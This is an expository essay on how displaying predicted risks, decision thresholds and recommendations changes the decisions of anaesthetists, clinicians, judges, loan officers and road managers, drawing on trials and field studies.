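Two studies at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands examined how displaying a risk affected real patients. About four in ten surgical patients there felt sick or vomited within a day of a general anaesthetic. Anaesthetists can reduce the risk with three preventive drugs or by giving the anaesthetic through a vein instead of as a gas, but each measure adds cost and possible side effects. Guidelines therefore recommend more prevention for patients at higher risk.

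In *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription*, Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's predicted risk on their computer screen, without a recommendation, or to work as usual. In *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) showed a recommended treatment alongside the risk and compared patients before and after the change. In the last row of the table, an odds ratio below 1 means less sickness than with usual care.

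| | Risk alone | Risk with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Before-and-after comparison |
| Patients analysed | 11,613 | 1,483 |
| Preventive treatments | About twice the usual rate, and better matched to risk | 0.5 more per higher-risk patient |
| Odds ratio for sickness (95% confidence interval) | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.1) | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |

In the trial, seeing the probability changed what anaesthetists did but made little difference to how many patients felt sick. Sickness affected 41% of patients whose anaesthetist saw the risk and 43% of the others. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of 10 percentage points. The true effect was probably between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 2, based on a rough calculation from the odds ratio.

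The researchers offer several explanations. The model was only moderately good at distinguishing patients who became sick from those who did not. Given one of each, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who became sick about 68% of the time. The drugs may also work less well in ordinary patients than in the high-risk groups that earlier trials often studied. The anaesthetists working as usual already gave more preventive treatment to patients at higher risk, so the display had less to add.

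Another explanation is that anaesthetists who saw a high risk did too little about it. They mostly stopped at two treatments, although high-risk patients may need more. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that each treatment would cut the risk by a quarter, so a patient with a 60% risk would have a 45% risk after one treatment, 34% after two and 25% after three.

The anaesthetists therefore had to decide how many treatments to give, so a display would have needed one threshold for the first treatment, a higher one for the second, and so on. Those who saw only "60%" had to work out during the operation how many treatments that risk warranted. They had attended teaching sessions on how well the treatments worked, but these did not specify how many to use at a given risk.

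Kappen and colleagues later interviewed and surveyed anaesthetists who had taken part. They found that using the probability took considerable mental effort, especially for those who normally decided by intuition. The anaesthetists also had information of their own about patients, such as whether a patient was likely to need opioids, which increase the risk of sickness, or had a heart condition that made some of the drugs more dangerous. They suggested adding recommendations to make the tool easier to use.

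### What the before-and-after comparison leaves open

Patients were less likely to be sick when the hospital added recommendations (odds ratio 0.60). An odds ratio of 0.60 would lower the trial control group's rate of 43% to about 31%. The reduction was larger among high-risk patients (odds ratio 0.45).

But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of other changes over the same period. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists who treated patients in the second study, 34 had been part of the trial and had received its results. Those results alone may have led them to give more preventive treatment. Kappen and colleagues still think the display is the likely cause, because both treatment and outcomes changed most where the predicted risk was highest. That is reasonable, but the same pattern could have appeared because anaesthetists had just learned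 that high-risk patients might need more treatment.

Nobody in the second study saw the risk without the recommendation, so the comparison with the first study is indirect. The first study also included patients who went home the same day, and the second did not. A better test would randomly assign anaesthetists in the same period to see the risk alone, the risk with a recommendation, or the risk with a line for each additional treatment.

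The rate of sickness also measures only part of the patients' health. The trial did not actively look for side effects. According to the later paper, a hospital that wants to eliminate sickness must give recommendations at lower risks and accept more drug use. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the side effects are compared with the sickness.

Automated emails improved treatment adherence only modestly in *Automated feedback modestly improves perioperative treatment adherence of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, which followed 57,401 patients at another hospital from 2015 to 2017. Anaesthesia staff first received emails about which of their patients had been sick, and later received daily emails before surgery with recommendations based on each patient's risk. One reason for the difference from Utrecht may be that these emails arrived before the operation, whereas the Utrecht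 system showed the risk on screen during it.

### What decision curve analysis can predict

Kappen and colleagues advise researchers to calculate whether a model could plausibly help before they run an expensive trial. Decision curve analysis is a common way to do this. It gives a model credit for each sick patient it correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each healthy patient it selects by mistake. The size of the penalty depends on the decision threshold:

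net benefit = (sick patients treated − healthy patients treated × threshold / (1 − threshold)) / all patients.

At a threshold of 10%, the penalty for each false alarm is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, because a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a model gives 400 patients a risk above 10%, of whom 135 have the disease and 265 don't. Treating everyone above the threshold then has a net benefit of (135 − 265/9)/1,000, or about 0.106.

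| Who gets treatment | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 150 | 850 | 56 |
| Everyone above 10% | 135 | 265 | 106 |
| Only those above 50% | 35 | 15 | 33 |

At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit is higher than that of treating everybody by 50 per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to finding 50 more sick people without treating any more healthy ones. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so doctors who weigh the harms differently can look it up at their own threshold. A model is worth considering at a given threshold if its curve is above the curves for treating everybody and treating nobody at that point.

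But the third row assumes that doctors act at 10%. The last row shows the result if they see the same probabilities but wait until a patient is more likely than not to be sick. The net benefit falls to 33, lower than if they ignored the model and treated everybody. The penalty in that row is still one ninth because acting at the wrong threshold doesn't change the harms. A decision curve therefore shows that a model could help at a given threshold, but only a study of real users can show whether they act at that threshold.

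The usual comparison with treating everybody or nobody can also make a model look more useful than it is. In Utrecht, the real alternative was anaesthetists who already gave high-risk patients more treatment. A model could easily have a higher net benefit than treating everybody and still add little to these doctors' judgement. The net benefit calculation also depends on treatment working as well as expected, which the Utrecht researchers came to doubt.

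### Getting clinicians to notice the cut-off

Some hospitals spare clinicians from interpreting a probability by alerting them only when a risk passes a fixed cut-off. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two ways of doing this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. When the risk was 2% or more, the system randomly showed either a pop-up window or a less intrusive message in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score". Moving the cursor over the message opened the same window.

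Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits (42%) with the pop-up, but only 12 of 307 (4%) with the quiet message. Both groups used the same model and cut-off, so the difference came from how hard the message was to overlook. A threshold display in the corner of a screen might also be overlooked, however well it explained the decision.

Clinicians responded to the pop-up by choosing an assessment in 121 visits, 42% of all visits with a pop-up, but the records contained an assessment for only 63 of them. Those 63 were 22% of all visits with a pop-up, compared with 8% of similar visits a year earlier. The pop-up therefore probably increased assessments, but by much less than if clinicians had done every assessment they chose.

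Neither display had a measurable effect on health, because the records showed no suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or related hospital visits in either group during the following 30 days. The 561 patients had an average predicted risk of slightly more than 3%, which implies about 19 attempts. Some patients may have been treated elsewhere after an attempt, and the assessments may have prevented a few attempts, but a gap this large suggests that the model overstated the risk in these clinics.

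An assessment is a further test before treatment, so its cut-off should match the lower of the two thresholds in Pauker and Kassirer's model. The researchers chose 2% because earlier work had found the greatest concentration of risk above it. They did not weigh the drawbacks of an assessment against the harm of missing someone at risk. If the true risk was far below 2%, the higher rate of assessment is harder to judge, because some clinicians who ignored the message may have been right to do so.

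The label "elevated suicide risk score" also covered every patient above the cut-off, whether their risk was 2% or 10%. Clinicians who have to choose whom to see first may want more detail. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), four clinicians who treat heart disease criticised an AI explanation that placed patients in a risk band from 67% to 100%. One cardiologist complained that it did not help in deciding which patient to deal with first.

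Walsh and colleagues call for larger trials that measure suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a trial of a suicide risk model among mental health patients in three large American health systems. In this trial, a high predicted risk can prompt a fuller assessment even if the patient denies suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire.

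### Cancer prompts in general practice

Even a prominent prompt can't do much if clinicians already act at the right point. *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* (Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested software in 40 Australian general practices. The software searched patients' records for abnormal blood test results that can be a sign of cancer, such as anaemia or a high platelet count. Doctors saw a flag and a follow-up recommendation based on fixed test values, but no probability of cancer.

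After a year, 76.0% of flagged patients in practices with the software had received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70.0% in the control practices. Adjusting for differences between practices reduced the gap to 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 7.9. The researchers had expected only 30% of control patients to receive proper follow-up, so the software had far fewer oversights to correct than they had anticipated.

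This outcome again measured action. The researchers did not use cancer diagnoses as their main outcome because cancer is too rare in general practice, so even a clear increase in follow-up would have left its effect on patients' health uncertain. Doctors may also hesitate when the threshold changes. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2025), which evaluated the same software, notes that changing guidelines and revised cut-offs for PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, contribute to lower follow-up of men with raised results.

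A British trial called ERICA should provide more direct evidence on how showing probabilities affects health. Its software estimates a patient's risk of six types of cancer from the GP's records and prompts the GP when the risk reaches 2%. Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, describe these prompts as interrupting the consultation, so GPs are unlikely to overlook them. The main outcome is how advanced patients' cancers are at diagnosis, a much closer measure of health than the number of tests or referrals. In August 2025, Cancer Research UK's *A trial assessing at the usefulness of electronic tools* listed the trial as closed to new patients, with no results yet.

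## Who sets the threshold in working institutions, and do people keep to it?

A threshold printed on a screen reflects someone's costs, but a single decision can affect several people whose costs differ.

Suppose a hospital monitor estimates a 7% chance that a sleeping patient is developing a serious infection. A nurse can wake the patient and take blood. The invented figures below put the downsides for everyone on one scale.

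| Who bears the cost | Needless check | Missed infection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Nurse | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Hospital | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| All three together | 10 | 170 | 6% |

The patient loses a little sleep from a needless check but could lose far more from a missed infection. The nurse has a higher threshold because a check on a busy night takes time away from other patients. If all three agree that the probability is 7%, the patient and the hospital should want the check and the nurse should not. On a quiet night, the nurse's loss from a needless check might be only 2, and the nurse's threshold would fall to about 4%.

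Adding up the losses gives a threshold of about 6%, but someone has to decide how a patient's lost sleep compares with a nurse's lost time. If the hospital shows its own 5% threshold on the screen, it is asking the nurse to accept the hospital's weighting of those losses. That may be reasonable, but a nurse who weighs them differently has a reason to depart from the threshold even after reading it correctly.

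### Letting operators set the line

An institution could let its staff set the cut-off themselves. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested whether people can do this well. Engineering students played quality inspectors who judged whether each product was faulty from only a red or green light. They set the light's cut-off by moving a line along a bar, and could change it after every ten products.

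The screen always showed how common faults were and what each error cost, but never the decision threshold. A third of the students saw nothing more. Another third also saw the predictive values of each cut-off they tried, meaning how likely a fault would be after a red light and after a green one. The rest also saw how often the light would turn red for faulty products and for good ones.

In the first experiment, which had 72 students, the penalty was 120 points for one type of error and 50 for the other. The decision threshold, which was also the best cut-off for the light, was therefore 29% when misses had the larger penalty and 71% when false alarms did.

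Students who saw predictive values lost 8.7 points per product on average, compared with 11.8 for those who saw only the costs and the fault rate. When the costs changed, students moved the cut-off in the right direction, but only about a quarter as far as they should have. Meyer and Kuchar describe the same pattern, known as "sluggish beta", in other experiments.

A second experiment, with 57 students, used different fault rates and costs, and the students who saw predictive values again scored best. The table shows their average settings converted into probabilities. The last column shows how likely a fault was at the point where their light turned red.

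| Products with faults | More expensive error | Correct threshold | Students' line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 29% | 50% |
| 15% | False alarm | 71% | 55% |
| 85% | Miss | 29% | 46% |
| 85% | False alarm | 71% | 50% |
| 30% | Miss | 15% | 39% |
| 30% | False alarm | 71% | 61% |
| 85% | False alarm | 71% | 53% |

So even the students with the most useful information set their thresholds too close to 50%, as the players in Bolton and Katok's payment game seem to have done. Botzer and colleagues doubt that the students simply ignored the costs. Many students said they had looked for a setting that gave about 95% on one of the figures shown and about 85% on another, but those targets don't depend on what an error costs.

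Students also did not always follow the light whose threshold they had set. In the first experiment they followed it 90% to 95% of the time, although they had no other evidence about the product and would have earned more by always following it. They were more likely to go against a red light when faults were rare and a green one when faults were common.

Botzer and colleagues also describe a more encouraging 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, in which people who adjusted their own cut-offs did nearly as well as people whose system set the best one automatically. Even so, the people adjusting their own cut-offs moved them in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

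Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that this kind of control helps only users who have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. The students had unusually good information, because they knew the costs and the fault rate and learned the right answer after every product. The owner of a leak detector would learn much more slowly. After raising the siren's cut-off, the owner would notice fewer alarms within days, but might not have a leak for years, and so might never find out that the new setting would miss one.

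### A visible cut-off for sleep specialists

Some professionals may not want this control. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings. An AI suggested where arousals began. The transparent version of its display also plotted the AI's confidence at each moment, with a line at the model's cut-off of 0.11.

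This was close to a threshold display, but the line marked when the AI would suggest an arousal, not when a scorer should accept one. The researchers chose 0.11 to maximise a measure that counts a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. On a measure that counts them equally, the best cut-off would have been 0.29. The line's position therefore depended heavily on a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even though it looked like a property of the model.

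Four of the eight scorers wanted a higher cut-off, three thought it was right and one wanted it lower. Those who wanted it higher complained about the time they spent on false suggestions, and one preferred adding a few missed arousals by hand to deleting many wrong ones. Yet six of the eight opposed a slider for changing the cut-off. Kraft and colleagues suggest offering two or three tested settings instead, which would let a clinic choose between priorities without asking each scorer to find the right number.

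Eight people can show that this objection exists, but not how common it is. If scorers in general were evenly divided, a group of eight would still include six or more opponents about one time in seven. Even if these eight were a random sample, the true share of opponents could be anywhere from about 35% to 97% by a standard calculation. The study also recorded only their opinions about a slider, not how well they would have set one.

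The study can't show whether the line improved scoring either. When scorers used the AI to check their finished work, they did about 30% better with the transparent version than with the opaque one, relative to the AI's performance. But the transparent version also explained which signals had influenced the AI, and each version came with a different patient's recording. Scorers also rated higher on this measure if they agreed with the kind of labels used to train the AI. When Kraft and colleagues judged the scorers against their own consensus instead, AI help made no difference on average.

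### Judges who see a recommendation

In the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, the institution set the threshold shown on the screen. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or to require cash bail. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a randomised study of 1,891 cases that began in mid-2017. The case number determined whether the judge received a risk assessment.

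The assessment gave two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It also included a yes-or-no warning about violent crime and a recommendation of a signature bond, small cash bail or large cash bail. It did not give the judge a probability or a decision threshold. The judge could also consider the police account of the arrest and what a defence lawyer said about the person's job and family, so the judge could have a lot of information that the assessment lacked.

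The average effects on judges' decisions were mostly insignificant, but the averages hide some movement. The table combines the two levels of cash bail.

| | Assessment withheld | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, all cases | 75% | 74% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond when the system recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the system recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

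Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it more often, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. But some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, so the overall share of signature bonds barely changed. Judges who saw the recommendation still rejected cash bail in almost half of the cases where the system advised it.

Imai and colleagues find that always following the recommendations would have led to worse decisions than the judges' own, so these departures were not a failure. They could estimate only a range for this comparison, because nobody can observe whether a person held on cash bail would have committed a crime if released. They also find that showing judges the assessment did not significantly improve their decisions.

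The comparison also depends on whose harm counts. Unnecessary bail mostly harms the arrested person, while a crime by someone the judge released harms the public. Imai and colleagues find that judges acting alone are preferable to the system acting alone when unnecessary bail is treated as a serious harm relative to a new crime. Someone who cared much less about unnecessary bail could not draw that conclusion from the same data.

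### Comparing cases on either side of an official line

The Wisconsin study measures the effect of the whole assessment, so it can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores. Comparing cases just above and just below an official cut-off can separate them, if the scores are fine-grained enough.

A hypothetical child protection office scores each report of possible harm from 0 to 100, and its software recommends an investigation for scores of 70 or more. Staff see both the score and the recommendation. Reports scored 69 and 70 carry almost the same risk, so if staff investigate 45% of reports at 69 and 60% at 70, the recommendation probably caused most of the jump. If the investigation rate instead rises smoothly through 70, staff are responding to the score or to their own knowledge of the family, and the threshold has little influence.

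The same comparison can help the office judge whether the threshold is in the right place. Suppose investigations find a child in danger in 9 of every 100 reports that score 69, and in 12 of every 100 that score 70. The 15 extra investigations found 3 more children in danger, a rate of 20%. If the office considers an investigation worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, its threshold is too high, because it leaves out families just below 70 who probably face nearly the same risk.

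These results apply only near the threshold of 70, so they don't show how staff treat a family who scores 95 or what would happen if the office stopped showing scores. The jump may also include the effect of other rules that begin at 70, such as a requirement to explain to a manager why there was no investigation. If staff who know the threshold can re-enter a detail to push a family over it, the families on the two sides are no longer alike.

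The Wisconsin scores have only six levels, too few for a clean comparison of this kind, because people on neighbouring levels can differ in ways that matter to a judge. For example, a pending criminal charge alone can move someone from level 1 to level 2 on the scale for missing a court date. A difference in bail between neighbouring levels would therefore reflect both the recommendation and the charge itself.

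### Loan officers who overrule the AI

A lender can depart from its own system's threshold on a large scale. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI decided every application alone. Regulators then capped interest rates, the AI rejected more applicants than the company wanted, and the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

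A cap on interest moves the decision threshold even if the borrowers stay the same. Suppose a loan earns 20 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if they default. The lender breaks even at a 25% chance of default. If a cap cuts the earnings to 12, the break-even point falls to about 17%, and an AI that uses the new threshold will correctly reject applicants whose risk falls between the two figures. But a lender that also values growth may want some of those customers.

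The officers saw a report with the AI's decision and its suggested loan amount, interest rate and term, and then spent about half an hour online with the applicant. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers' decisions reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the money lent, compared with what the AI's recommendations would have produced. The median effect was close to zero, and officers increased profit in 52% of cases.

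The officers therefore added little on average, but individual results varied widely. They did better when their written comments contained information that the AI could not easily use, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a relative's promise of support. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were deciding late on a Friday, when weekly targets were due. Each rejection sets back an officer who is behind on a target, so the officer's threshold for rejecting a loan rises above the company's.

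In July 2024, the company began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. Most of these pressures then did less harm, although the pressure from lagging behind colleagues did not ease. Officers also made better use of what they learned from applicants. Complicated applications and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the new policy made the job more demanding. These are correlations, and the study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good customers the officers turned away. The profit under the AI's recommendations was also calculated, not observed.

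Chen and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment on trade credit by Costello, Down and Mehta, in which half of the lenders received extra freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations. On average, that freedom reduced credit risk.

But more discretion does not always lead to better decisions. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 ASU News interview, information systems researcher Tian Lu discusses a field experiment with loan evaluators. The AI was already highly accurate. Evaluators improved on it by correcting its mistakes in a small number of cases, but those who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse.

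Lu's study varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Seeing the factors did not make evaluators disagree with the AI substantially more often, but it made their disagreements more accurate. They were more likely to object when the factors seemed to contradict each other, as they might if the AI rejected an applicant while listing mostly favourable facts. They wrongly rejected fewer applicants, without a significant rise in bad loans. The interview gives no effect sizes, so the gain could be small.

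The evaluators saw reasons but no threshold. Reasons can reveal that the AI has misjudged a case, while a threshold would show whether the mistake is likely to matter. A lender could test both by adding a threshold line to half of the displays in an experiment like Lu's.

### Probabilities for icy roads

The road-salting games have a real counterpart at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. In their talk *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts*, Odbert and Shapland (2018) compared single-number forecasts with probabilities for two winter nights.

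| Place | Forecast minimum road temperature | Action it suggests | Chance of freezing | Action it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk | 3°C | None | 10% | Be ready |
| Herefordshire | 0.5°C | Perhaps treat | 0% | Perhaps none |

The county with the warmer forecast had the greater risk of ice because its forecast was much less certain, so a road manager who looked only at the temperatures would have misjudged which county was more at risk.

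Odbert and Shapland then combine the chance of ice with the chance that ice would cause harm at that place and time. As the combined risk rises, their chart moves from no action to consulting a meteorologist, then to warning signs, and finally to treating the road. A 10% chance of ice could justify salting a steep road before the morning rush but not an empty lane at midnight. The intermediate steps also suit a manager who can wait.

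They propose a similar approach for fog at Heathrow airport. In their example, a yes-or-no forecast gives two landing rates, 44 aircraft an hour without fog and 27 with it. A forecast with several levels of likelihood adds rates of 38 and 30, so the airport can respond to a small chance of fog without cutting landings by more than a third.

The chart gives no general threshold at which a council should send out the lorries, and the talk raises that as an open question. Richardson quotes a threshold of 12.5% for winter gritting from earlier work. The Norfolk night would fall just below it, which fits the advice to be ready. But each council would need its own threshold, and the people who save money on salt do not always bear the risk of skidding. Odbert and Shapland presented the chart as a proposal, with national guidance due in October 2018. They did not measure whether it changed managers'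 decisions, salt use or the number of accidents.

### What the law requires operators to know

The law in Europe and the United States gives operators some right to understand a system, but not to see its threshold. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 13 will require providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 14 will require a design that lets overseers interpret the system's output correctly, stay aware of the danger of over-reliance, and disregard the output when they see fit. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions. According to Food and Drug Administration guidance, one is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. None of these provisions explicitly requires a display to show the decision threshold or the harms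 weighed in setting it. A clinician who sees only "No treatment needed" would find it hard to review that advice without knowing what level of risk the developer considered too low to treat.
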